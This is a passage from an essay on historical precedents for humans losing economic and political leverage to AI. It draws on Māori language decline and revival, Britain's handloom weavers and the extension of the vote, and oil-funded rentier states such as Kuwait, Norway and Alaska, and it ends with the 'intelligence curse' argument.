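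Adding bilingual speakers changes the result only under certain conditions. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* found that two languages can coexist if they are similar enough, as Galician and Spanish are, but Māori and English are unrelated. *Modelling endangered languages* (Wang and Minett, 2008) also included bilinguals, but according to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), its model still predicts extinction unless somebody intervenes once the number of speakers falls below a threshold. The review also describes a model in which languages can coexist because each community's population can grow. That is relevant to Māori, whose population grew roughly ninefold between 1896 and 1981.

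Policy can also change the outcome by changing $s$. Abrams and Strogatz point to Quebec, where laws, schooling and advertising raised the status of French. When they let a government raise $s$ as a language declined, the model settled into lasting bilingualism. For New Zealand, this suggests that a temporary campaign may not be enough, because the decline resumes when support stops unless the language has passed the tipping point.

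### Language nests, official status and broadcasting

Students led the early campaign for the language. NZHistory's *Decline and revival* describes how three groups, including Ngā Tamatoa (The Young Warriors), petitioned Parliament in 1972 to promote it, with more than 30,000 signatures. The first officially bilingual school opened in 1978.

By then, many parents could not have taught their children Māori. Kōhanga reo, or language nests, gave children another way to learn it. In these preschools, children hear only Māori all day, often from people of their grandparents' generation. The first opened in 1982, and three years later there were 416, with more than 6,000 children. Parents commonly paid $25 a week for each child.

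The children soon spoke Māori fluently, but parents complained that their children lost the language after about six months at an English-speaking primary school. So from 1985, Māori communities opened primary schools that taught in Māori. Many ordinary schools also set up Māori-language classes, which eventually had more pupils than the separate schools.

In 1986 the Tribunal found that the Crown had broken a Treaty promise to protect the language. It recommended official status and the right to schooling in Māori for any child whose parents wanted it, but opposed making Māori a compulsory subject. Māori became an official language on 1 August 1987, the same day the Māori Language Commission opened, according to *About all the Māori nonsense* (Higgins, 2022).

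Broadcasting took longer, and campaigners fought the government through the courts over its duty to put the Māori language on the air. In 1993 the state set up an agency to fund Māori programmes, and a national Māori television channel began in 2004, just before viewers started leaving television for the internet. The share of New Zealanders aged 15 to 19 who had watched a Māori programme in the past year fell from 25% in 2016 to 18% in 2021, according to the *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* by the Māori Language Commission (Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori).

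### How much of the language came back

The 2023 census counted 213,849 people who could hold a conversation about everyday things in Māori, up from 148,395 in 2013 and the most ever. These speakers made up 4.3% of New Zealanders in 2023, the same share as in 2001. But the share of Māori who could speak the language fell from 24.8% to 20.5% between 2001 and 2023.

The number of Māori who speak the Māori language rose by 39% in that time, while the Māori population grew by about 69%, judging by the census shares. Part of that growth probably came from people who had not previously described themselves as Māori, and the Tribunal had predicted in 1986 that more people would claim their Māori ancestry. These people may be less likely to speak the language, so the share of Māori who speak it could have fallen without Māori-speaking families giving it up.

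The share of Māori who said they could speak the language at least fairly well fell from 30% in 2016 to 26% in 2023, and Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori reports that people are using it less at home. The number of Māori-language preschools fell from 565 in 2002 to 454 in 2023. Enrolment in Māori-language primary education rose by 45% between 2000 and 2024, but only 15% of Māori primary pupils and 7% of Māori secondary pupils are in Māori-language education.

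*Contrasting statistical indicators of Māori language revitalization* (Lane, 2020) reports more hopeful evidence. At least four surveys have asked people which language they learned first, and Lane found strong evidence in their answers that more children were again learning Māori from infancy. The census question does not show this clearly because people interpret it in different ways. In a 2021 survey of public servants, 9.5% said they spoke Māori at least fairly well, but only 6% said they could hold an everyday conversation. But Lane's evidence mostly concerns people born before 1999, so it cannot show whether the recent decline in home use will undo the gain.

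The recovery is small compared with the decline. The share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 95% in 1900 to 18%, then rose by 7 percentage points before falling again. Even this comparison overstates the recovery, because holding a conversation is an easier test than fluency. A 1995 survey found only about 22,000 highly fluent adults, because older speakers were dying faster than new speakers were reaching their level.

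The recovery is much more impressive when compared with what would probably have happened without the revival. In 1975, fewer than 5% of Māori schoolchildren spoke the language, and those children are now in their fifties and sixties. If later generations had learned it at the same rate, perhaps one Māori in twenty would speak it today instead of one in five.

Forecasts for Māori disagree. An official model predicts 260,000 conversational speakers by 2040, or 4.8% of the population. Barrett-Walker, Plank and colleagues (2020), in *Kia Kaua Te Reo E Rite Ki Te Moa, Ka Ngaro*, used Welsh data to model how people move between levels of proficiency. They concluded that Welsh would thrive but that Māori was heading for extinction at current rates of learning, and they identified strategies that could return Māori to growth. The number of speakers could well grow until 2040, as it did before the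 1970s, even if the language later dies out. The forecast for Welsh is encouraging, because Welsh was one of the declining languages to which Abrams and Strogatz had fitted their model.

### Treaty settlements and the politics of the Treaty

Compensation for land came later and restored much less. The tribes of Waikato-Tainui, from whom the Crown had confiscated about 1.2 million acres, settled in 1995 for NZ$170 million in land and money. A common estimate puts their loss at NZ$12 billion, so they recovered about 1.4% of it. Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe of the South Island, settled for the same amount in 1998. Its estimated losses range from NZ$12 billion to more than NZ$20 billion. By 2018, all settlements totalled about NZ$2.2 billion.

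These estimates depend heavily on the methods used to value land that settlers later improved and to count lost income, but the settlements fall far short of full compensation under any plausible method. The government also refused to take back private land, so tribes could recover only what the Crown still owned or could buy from willing sellers. Māori freehold land now makes up about 5% of the country.

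Ngāi Tahu has reinvested its settlement money and built up assets worth about NZ$2 billion. Some of this came from a clause in its settlement that entitles it to further payments as the total paid to all tribes rises. The tribe has far more economic influence than it had in 1998, and because it owns the assets collectively, no single member can sell them.

The language's official standing has proved easier to reverse than the settlements. The coalition that took office in 2023 agreed that most public agencies should put their English names first and communicate mainly in English. In 2024 the government abolished a separate Māori health authority. ACT, a libertarian party in the coalition, also introduced a bill to define the Treaty's principles in law. Its supporters wanted the same rights for every citizen, while opponents said it would erase promises the Crown had made specifically to Māori.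 Tens of thousands of people marched to Parliament in November 2024, and Parliament rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11 the following April.

### What the case can tell us about AI

Carvalho writes that the colonial devastation of Indigenous societies may be the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI, a collapse in human productivity. In his account, colonial governments seized land and children and suppressed customs. Communities lost their role models, and their members then struggled both to join the new economy and to keep up the old way of life. He thinks AI could start a similar spiral, in which young people stop learning skills that machines have mastered and the next generation has fewer capable people to learn from.

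The history of the Māori language supports the part of this argument about feedback. Parents stopped teaching the language when it was no longer economically useful, and within a generation children had too few speakers to learn from. Recovery then required new institutions, because parents who had never learned the language could not teach it. If people stopped learning to write or do mathematics because machines did it better, these abilities might be equally hard to restore.

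The comparison is much weaker as evidence of a general collapse in ability. Māori children who lost their language learned English, which gave them access to schools and jobs, whereas people in Carvalho's scenario lose skills and gain nothing in return. Hunn's report did find that in 1961 Māori lived 15 years less than Europeans and were three times as likely to be unemployed. But Māori had also lost most of their land and faced discrimination, so the figures don't isolate the harm caused by cultural loss.

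Carvalho's spiral also requires neither conquest nor disease. The Māori population had fallen by more than half before most families switched to English, and teachers beat children for speaking Māori, whereas students leave tasks to machines without being forced to. Māori labour also kept its value, since employers in the growing cities wanted Māori workers. English spread partly because it led to wages, and that motive would largely disappear in a post-labour economy. The comparison is most likely to hold for relative numbers. By 1901 Europeans outnumbered Māori by almost twenty to one, and AI systems could multiply much faster than settlers arrived.

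Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous history to illustrate a milder future, in which human culture might flourish while machines produce and consume most of the world's culture. They suggest that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with more elaborate traditional art, wider sharing of knowledge through digital media and stronger links between tribes. Yet these cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

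The Māori language has a record number of speakers and its own television channel, and in 2023, 60% of New Zealanders thought it should be a core subject in primary schools. Yet fewer than one in twenty New Zealanders can hold a conversation in it, and its use at home is falling. Public displays are a poor guide to the state of a culture, because a language can be prominent in art, ceremonies and broadcasting while fewer parents speak it to their children.

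The milder future also depends on conditions that conquest did not destroy. Māori had seats in Parliament from 1867, a treaty they could cite in court and, eventually, the sympathy of many other New Zealanders. Non-Māori enrolments in college and university courses in the language more than doubled between 2013 and 2024. The Crown neglected its promises for over a century before Māori persuaded it to honour some of them. People who lost influence to AI systems would need comparable political and legal leverage over whoever controlled the state, and the new majority might not want to learn their language.

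## Handloom weavers and the later gains of British workers

Māori labour kept its value while Māori lost their land and language. Britain's handloom weavers, by contrast, lost the value of their work to a machine. Few of them recovered, but later generations of British workers earned far more than the weavers had, formed legal unions and won the vote.

### Why the number of weavers rose before it fell

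Inventors mechanised the spinning of cotton into yarn before they mechanised weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century but only 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. Allen (2017) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that the number of cotton weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792. Families could learn the work easily and do it at home, and in the best years weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

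The table combines figures from both papers. Earnings are in old pence, of which there were 240 to the pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Average weekly earnings (pence) | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 10% |
| 1830–32 | 227,000–240,000 | 75 | 55% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | | 71% |
| 1850 | 40,000–43,000 | | 97% |

Handloom weavers' earnings fell between 1806 and 1820 at a rate that halved them every 11 years. The number of weavers started to fall only after 1831, and then halved in about nine years.

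Weavers' pay fell by more than half while power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth, so machines probably did not cause all of that early fall. The trade had gained 56,000 weavers since 1806, and anyone who could get a loom could undercut the others. But in Allen's own estimates, calculated from the prices of cloth and yarn, weavers' earnings stayed high until about 1817. If they are right, more of the fall was due to the power loom, which improved quickly in the 1820s.

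The weavers' losses were very large whichever dates are used. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly pay had bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. After paying for its looms and rent, a family of six near Colne in Lancashire had nearly 47 shillings a week left in 1814 and less than 8 in 1833. Acemoglu and Johnson note that unsympathetic witnesses described the same collapse as the weavers who were petitioning for help and so had a reason to exaggerate.

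### How good pay hastened the power loom

Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity led to their replacement. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. The slower machine could compete because factories ran it for longer hours, hired women at lower wages to operate it, and avoided paying the high wages that hand weavers then earned.

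Allen calculates that when a standard piece of cloth sold for about 300 pence, a power loom could cover its costs at 33 picks a minute, provided the factory also had a new machine for preparing the threads. If weavers had earned only 70% of a building labourer's wage, as they did around 1770, the cloth would have sold for 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute. No power loom was that fast until around 1820, so somebody would have had to pay for many more years of development before earning anything.

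The Irish linen industry offers some support for Kulveit and colleagues' model, in which wages rise before automation finally destroys them. Power looms could weave linen with minor changes, but manufacturers in Ulster still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when wages were very low. They began to switch to power looms after famine and emigration had made labour scarcer and more expensive.

### What happened to the weavers

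Many weavers kept working at home for longer hours and less money. Some historians think the weavers were too proud to accept factory discipline, but they also had few other jobs to go to. Cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820, about half the number of handloom weavers, and factory owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. No other industry was growing fast enough to absorb the rest.

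Weavers who left the trade often moved into other hand trades. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) describes how some took up stocking knitting, which was also easy to learn, and drove down pay there until steam-powered factories replaced that trade too. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a handloom weaver. Many workers were left behind, since about one working man in ten had been a handloom weaver in 1820.

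Weavers had little political influence. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and unions were illegal until 1824. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them from weaving districts, gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. Cavalry charged the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

In the same year, the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. He wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though nobody has found direct proof.

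### Whether wages stagnated

The average British worker also gained little at first. According to *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage grew by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker grew by 90% and the average real wage by 123%. The paper's title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845, just as the period of slow wage growth was ending. A weaver who started work at 20 in 1805 would have been 55 before average wages began to grow steadily.

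The economist Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, while Allen finds 25%. They largely agree about money wages but disagree about prices. Clark at first assumed that bread and flour took up 18.5% of a working family's spending, partly based on a political pamphlet from 1734, whereas most estimates are around 30%. He later raised his figure, but Acemoglu and Johnson still find Allen's index more convincing because of other problems with Clark's food prices.

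In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. A mill worker's pay might then buy much more cloth but hardly any more bread, even though employers kept no larger share of the proceeds. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) cites Crafts's figures for 1770 to 1820, when wages grew by 12% and output per worker by only 16%. These figures leave out the 1820s and 1830s, and so part of the pause.

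Two other findings make the period look less bleak. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) used the pay of workers hired by the year and concluded that estimates based on daily wages understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. But if people earned more because they worked more days, they gained less than they would have from a higher daily wage. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) suggests that slow wage growth may even have been a good outcome, given how fast the population grew.

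The pause in average wages is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The weavers' collapse is not in doubt, because it appears with both Clark's prices and Allen's.

### Rising demand for labour

Allen attributes the end of the pause to investment catching up with technology. New machines needed factories, and growing towns needed houses, so capital was scarce and profits rose from about 20% of national income to more than 40%. Workers saved almost nothing, but owners reinvested part of their profits. By mid-century, enough capital had built up for further investment to raise wages. Labour's share had fallen from about 60% to half, but it returned to 60% by around 1900.

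This mechanism works only if machines need workers. In Allen's model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 0.2, so when wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms use only about 2% more capital per worker. Owners who wanted to expand therefore had to hire. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove this limit, since capital could then expand production without workers.

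Allen's model contains no unions or votes, yet it reproduces the turn in wages at about the right time. He fitted it to the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, so its success at those two dates proves little, but he did not build in the timing of the turn.

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new kinds of work. Railways and heavy industry needed people to design, repair and maintain equipment and to keep records, and these jobs became widespread after about 1850. The cotton industry itself had about 427,000 workers in 1831, counting both factories and handlooms. The total fell to 330,000 in 1847 and recovered to 455,000 by 1862, but by then almost all of the workers were in factories, and most were not the people who had lost their work.

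### Unions and strikes

Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that higher productivity does not benefit workers unless they can bargain for a share of it. By 1860 the men who ran steam-powered lace machines had a union and high wages, and collective bargaining spread through the stocking trade in the 1860s. But unions arrived too late to have started the general rise in wages. They gained secure legal status only in 1871, and in 1888 they still had only about 750,000 members, roughly one worker in twenty.

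They could still have affected how much workers gained. Until 1875 an employee who broke a contract, for example by leaving for a better job, could go to prison. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers prosecuted more workers when business was booming and labour was scarce. After Parliament abolished the penalty, wages rose faster in the counties that had seen the most prosecutions. Rising demand for labour had strengthened these workers' bargaining position, but the law had kept them from taking full advantage of it.

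The success of strikes also depended on demand for labour. In 1889 London's dockers, among the worst-paid workers in the city, closed the port for five weeks and won a minimum of sixpence an hour. Handloom weavers had gone on strike in 1808 and 1818, but they were easier to replace and made no lasting gains.

### Why Parliament extended the vote

Most working men still had no vote when wages began to rise. The Reform Act of 1832 mainly benefited the middle class. The act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns, and after 1884 about 60% of men had it. The vote therefore cannot explain the start of the recovery, though it helped to secure later gains. In 1875, for example, a government competing for the votes of men enfranchised in 1867 abolished prison for breach of contract.

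Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Britain's elite shared the vote because it feared revolution. Their model explains why the elite did not simply offer money. Suppose that the poor can threaten a revolt in a fraction $q$ of years, and that the rich pay them an amount $T$ in those years and nothing in the others. If the poor value next year at a fraction $\beta$ of this year, then in a year of unrest the expected payments are worth

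$$T\left(1+\frac{\beta q}{1-\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.95$ and a threat in one year out of ten, the occasional payments are worth $2.9T$ to the poor. If the poor could vote themselves $T$ every year, they would have $20T$. A revolt worth $10T$ to them would therefore be better than occasional payments but worse than the vote. The rich cannot prevent such a revolt by promising to pay every year, because nobody can enforce the promise once the crowds have gone home.

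Surprisingly, the model also implies that the rich could keep the vote to themselves if the poor could threaten revolt every other year, because the payments would then be worth $10.5T$. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance before full democracy.

Other explanations do not rely on a threat of revolution. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians offer things that benefited everyone, such as the sewers and clean water that fast-growing cities badly needed. With few voters, politicians could win by handing out favours instead. Many historians put more weight on party competition. In 1866 the Conservatives helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill. A year later Benjamin Disraeli, their leader in the Commons, passed a more radical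 one, largely to outmanoeuvre his opponents.

The evidence that fear of revolution led to reform is strongest for 1832. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers across southern England smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that constituencies near these riots became more likely to elect supporters of reform. But in a later study of how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, they found that peaceful campaigning and political advantage also mattered. Violence in towns had some influence on the vote, but they could not detect any effect of violence in the countryside.

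Unrest alone was also not enough to win the vote. The Chartists, a mass movement for votes for all men, collected more than three million signatures in 1842 and organised large demonstrations in 1848, but Parliament refused them both times. Riots broke out in London's Hyde Park before the 1867 Reform Act, but the demonstrations of 1884 were mostly peaceful. Fear of revolt was probably an important cause of reform in 1832 and a weaker one later, when competition between parties explains more.

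### Whether educated workers made democracy possible

The Nobel prize-winning economist Roger Myerson links democracy to the kind of work that machines leave for people. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026), he argues that nineteenth-century motors replaced muscle, while electricity made human brains more useful by carrying information quickly over long distances. In the twentieth century, a growing share of people worked with information in large organisations. Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread.

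AI could reverse the process because it substitutes for the same people. Myerson divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs online during the Covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Networkers' jobs are most at risk because AI can learn from records of what they read and write. Companies and governments could then grow while fewer people ran them. Myerson suggests taxing AI to pay for education, since people may otherwise stop investing in skills that employers no longer reward.

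British history fits this argument poorly at first. Allen found little increase in literacy or schooling during the Industrial Revolution, and no sign that employers were paying more for education. The power loom replaced experienced men with women and children who needed less skill. Parliament gave many manual workers the vote in 1867 and 1884, before Britain had a large educated workforce. Myerson's claim is mainly about the twentieth century and other countries, where it could still be right. But democracies also build schools, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Myerson calls current predictions about AI's effects informed speculation.

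Another objection is that AI need not replace educated people. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, points out that companies could use AI to create new tasks for workers, who would still need bargaining power to share the gains. This hope is reasonable while people can do some things better than machines. In a post-labour economy, machines would do the new tasks too, and would replace the caretakers whom Myerson expects to keep their jobs.

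Workers' education may matter less than whether anyone needs their work. The dockers of 1889 had little schooling, but ships could not unload without them. The British government also needed working people as taxpayers and soldiers, whereas some states can live on oil revenue. In 1918, towards the end of a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. The weavers' grandchildren could recover what the weavers had lost because employers and the state still depended on them.

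## Citizens of states that live on oil

A government that sells oil needs its people's taxes much less than Britain's did when it extended the vote. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, in which foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it. For three generations, some Gulf families have had secure incomes and little say in how the state spends its money. They are the closest current example of people whose government can do without their work.

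### How taxation could lead to representation

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers shared power largely because they needed money and men for war. Wealthy subjects could hide their money or refuse to lend it, so rulers often found it easier to bargain with them than to use force. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but he had to recall it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. Parliament then used its control of taxation to limit his powers.

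Scholars of the Middle East reversed the argument. If a government lives on oil, its citizens have less to bargain with, and perhaps less reason to ask how it spends the money. If a protest halves the tax people pay, a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes loses 40% of its income, while one that gets 10% from taxes loses only 5% and can probably wait until the protesters give up.

Tilly did not think taxation always led to representation. Russian tsars took taxes and recruits from their peasants mostly by force. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that Middle Eastern taxpayers had ever demanded democracy in return. Heavy taxes led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to accountable government. The argument therefore seems to hold only where taxpayers are organised enough to negotiate.

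Oil money can also strengthen a government by paying for public jobs and gifts that keep people content, or for soldiers and police. An economy can grow on oil without the spread of education and skilled work that many scholars think leads to democracy.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

The "resource curse" is the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals do worse than others. Some versions of it concern growth or civil war. Ross tested the version about democracy with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. In simplified form, the estimate was

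$$D_t = 0.25\,D_{t-5} - 0.035\,O_{t-5} + \dots$$

Here $D$ is a country's democracy score from 0 to 10, and $O$ is the value of its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, with the two measured five years apart. The omitted terms cover other minerals, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of rich countries), and the year. A state as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports equalled about 45% of GDP, would lose roughly 1.5 points.

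The estimated harm to democracy was greater in poor countries. Ross considered a country of twenty million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. If income per person was $800 before the discovery, the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 within five years, even after allowing for the benefit of higher income. At $8,000, the score would fall by only 0.16. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many people and bring the state little rent, did not have this effect.

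Ross found only modest support for Tilly's mechanism. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier. Accounting for government spending reduced the estimated effect of oil by 7%, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6%, so most of the association between oil and autocracy remained unexplained.

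Many of the oil states are neighbours with similar histories. When Ross allowed for whatever else made the Arabian Peninsula different, the effect of oil shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant. He also ran a test with country fixed effects, which compares each country with its own past instead of with other countries. This matters because Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy without oil. In that test, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

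Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no resource curse. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected, and that at most eight might have been cursed.

The economist Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that most of the long series could not reveal a curse, because no country produced $100 worth of oil per inhabitant until 1918, and only four did in 1949. The theory also predicts a curse only when the government gets the money, and foreign companies kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated the contracts.

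Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that autocracies with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, autocracies without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. The gap was fivefold when they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers. The result held with country fixed effects and for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had judged many oil states by whether they became more democratic at all, instead of comparing them with states that had no oil, which had moved further towards democracy.

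Andersen and Ross make the stronger case in this exchange for the period since 1980. They chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the nationalisations give an independent reason for it. However, much of the evidence comes from a single wave of democratisation. The collapse of the Soviet bloc freed many countries with little oil at about the same time, so they are hardly independent tests. Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power, but nobody has measured precisely by how much.

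People can live well without having a say in how they are governed. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI before governments stop needing their citizens, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and an equally long-lived autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he took power, and built a welfare state.

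### Kuwait: a comfortable minority

Kuwait had about 5.1 million residents in mid-2025, of whom 1.55 million, or 30%, were citizens. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies. About four-fifths of employed citizens work for the government, which also provides free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and help with housing. Citizens pay no income tax. In its 2025–26 budget, the government expected oil to bring in about 84% of its revenue, and salaries and subsidies to take up most of its spending.

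Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on its merchants, who helped pay for the government through duties on trade and pearls. In 1938 leading merchants set up an elected council that tried to take control of the country's finances, including payments from the oil company. The ruler dissolved it within six months. Oil exports began in 1946. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil income made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

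Kuwaitis nevertheless gained more influence than most theories of the rentier state predict. The 1962 constitution created a National Assembly that could question and remove ministers. In 2006 the assembly voted to depose an emir who was too ill to rule. It also pressed the government to raise salaries and cancel citizens' debts, so part of its influence was over how the state shared out oil money.

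But Kuwait's emirs could take this influence away. They suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and in May 2024 Emir Mishal dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The assembly had sat for about fifty of the previous sixty-one years. Citizens kept their jobs and subsidies after each suspension. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food for over a year.

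Even the income depends on citizenship, which the government can withdraw. In the year after the assembly closed, the authorities stripped at least 37,000 people of their citizenship, more than 2% of all citizens. Many were women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. They had no elected body to appeal to, and some lost benefits they had relied on for decades.

The foreign workers complicate the idea that people have influence because others need them. Kuwait's economy would stop without them, yet they cannot vote, and employers can replace any one of them, just as employers could replace any one of Britain's handloom weavers. Citizens in a post-labour economy would be in a weaker position than these workers, because nobody would need the citizens even as a group.

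### Norway: a fund under an elected parliament

Norway's state also receives a great deal of oil money, partly through a 78% tax on oil companies' profits. It saves this income in a fund that invests abroad. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner, or $2 trillion, which is around 3.8 million kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, though nobody receives a personal share. Under a rule introduced in 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return, originally 4% a year and since 2017 about 3%. Withdrawals from the fund now pay for roughly a quarter of the national budget.

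The economist Steinar Holden doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway's example. When companies found large oil fields in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. Voters could punish a government that stole the oil money, and politicians could save it and trust their opponents not to spend it.

Norway has a large oil fund, but its government still needs its citizens' money. Most adults work, and taxes on the mainland economy pay for most public services. In the 2025 election, parties fought hard over a tax on personal wealth. Norway's history therefore cannot show whether its long-established democracy would be enough to preserve citizens' influence if the government did not need their taxes.

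### Alaska: a dividend that voters could not protect

Alaska pays its residents directly. Its voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 through a constitutional amendment that set aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and barred politicians from spending the principal. Governor Jay Hammond wanted residents to receive part of the earnings each year so they would have a personal reason to guard the fund. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. The state had abolished its income tax two years earlier, and it has no sales tax.

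A formula in state law set the total dividend at 10.5% of the fund's net income over the previous five years. If the fund had earned $12 billion in that time, residents would receive $1.26 billion, or $2,000 each for 630,000 people. The state paid what the formula required for over thirty years. In 1999, when politicians asked whether they could use some of the earnings for public services, 83% of voters said no.

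Then oil prices collapsed, and the state faced a deficit of more than $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not guarantee the payment. The constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend, so legislators had to approve the money every year and the governor could veto it.

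A 2018 law allowed the state to draw about 5% of the fund's value each year for both dividends and public services. Larger dividends have since left less money for schools, roads and health care. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year by promising full dividends and repayment of past cuts to them. In 2019 he vetoed over $400 million of other spending, including a large part of the state university's budget, then restored some of it after protests and a campaign to remove him from office. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, but fell to $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have paid about $3,800. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was probably the smallest ever.

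Alaskans could vote throughout, but they disagreed about what to give up. The state House passed an income tax in 2017, and the Senate rejected it. Cutting the dividend costs poor families much more, relative to their incomes, than an income tax would. A loss of $4,000 is 10% of income for a family of four earning $40,000, but 1% for one earning $400,000. The people with the most to lose from a tax preferred a smaller dividend, and the state cut the dividend.

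### Whether older institutions decide the outcome

Norway's experience fits a common view that oil does little harm if democracy comes first. Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, found that sudden gains in resource income had no effect on democracies and almost none on deeply entrenched autocracies, but made moderately entrenched autocracies significantly more autocratic. This suggests that new money mostly helps rulers who are strong enough to capture it but still have rivals to fear.

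Timing does not explain everything, since Venezuela had already been a major oil exporter for decades when it became a democracy in 1958. That democracy lasted about forty years before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled it. Countries with old democracies also tend to have educated, prosperous populations and diverse economies, which makes it hard to tell how much their democratic institutions contributed.

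Alaska's older institutions preserved the vote and the fund, but the dividend halved in a single year. Kuwait's citizens have kept a generous income for about eighty years without secure political influence. Payments to people without secure influence can therefore last several times as long as the samurai's stipends did after the Meiji Restoration. But Kuwait's rulers have unusual advantages. They share an enormous income among few people, and Kuwaiti officials and soldiers still help keep them in power.

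### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that AI could do to many countries what oil did to the worst-governed exporters. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring them money or can threaten their hold on power. For example, a government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a technology company offers free meals because skilled engineers could work elsewhere.

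Advanced AI would weaken the first reason much as oil does. It takes a huge amount of capital to develop, a few companies and states would control it, and it would produce income without many workers. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that this would not save teachers' jobs if nobody had a reason to pay for schools. They think the curse could be worse than oil's. Oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, and a government that expects its oil to run out has a reason to educate its citizens.

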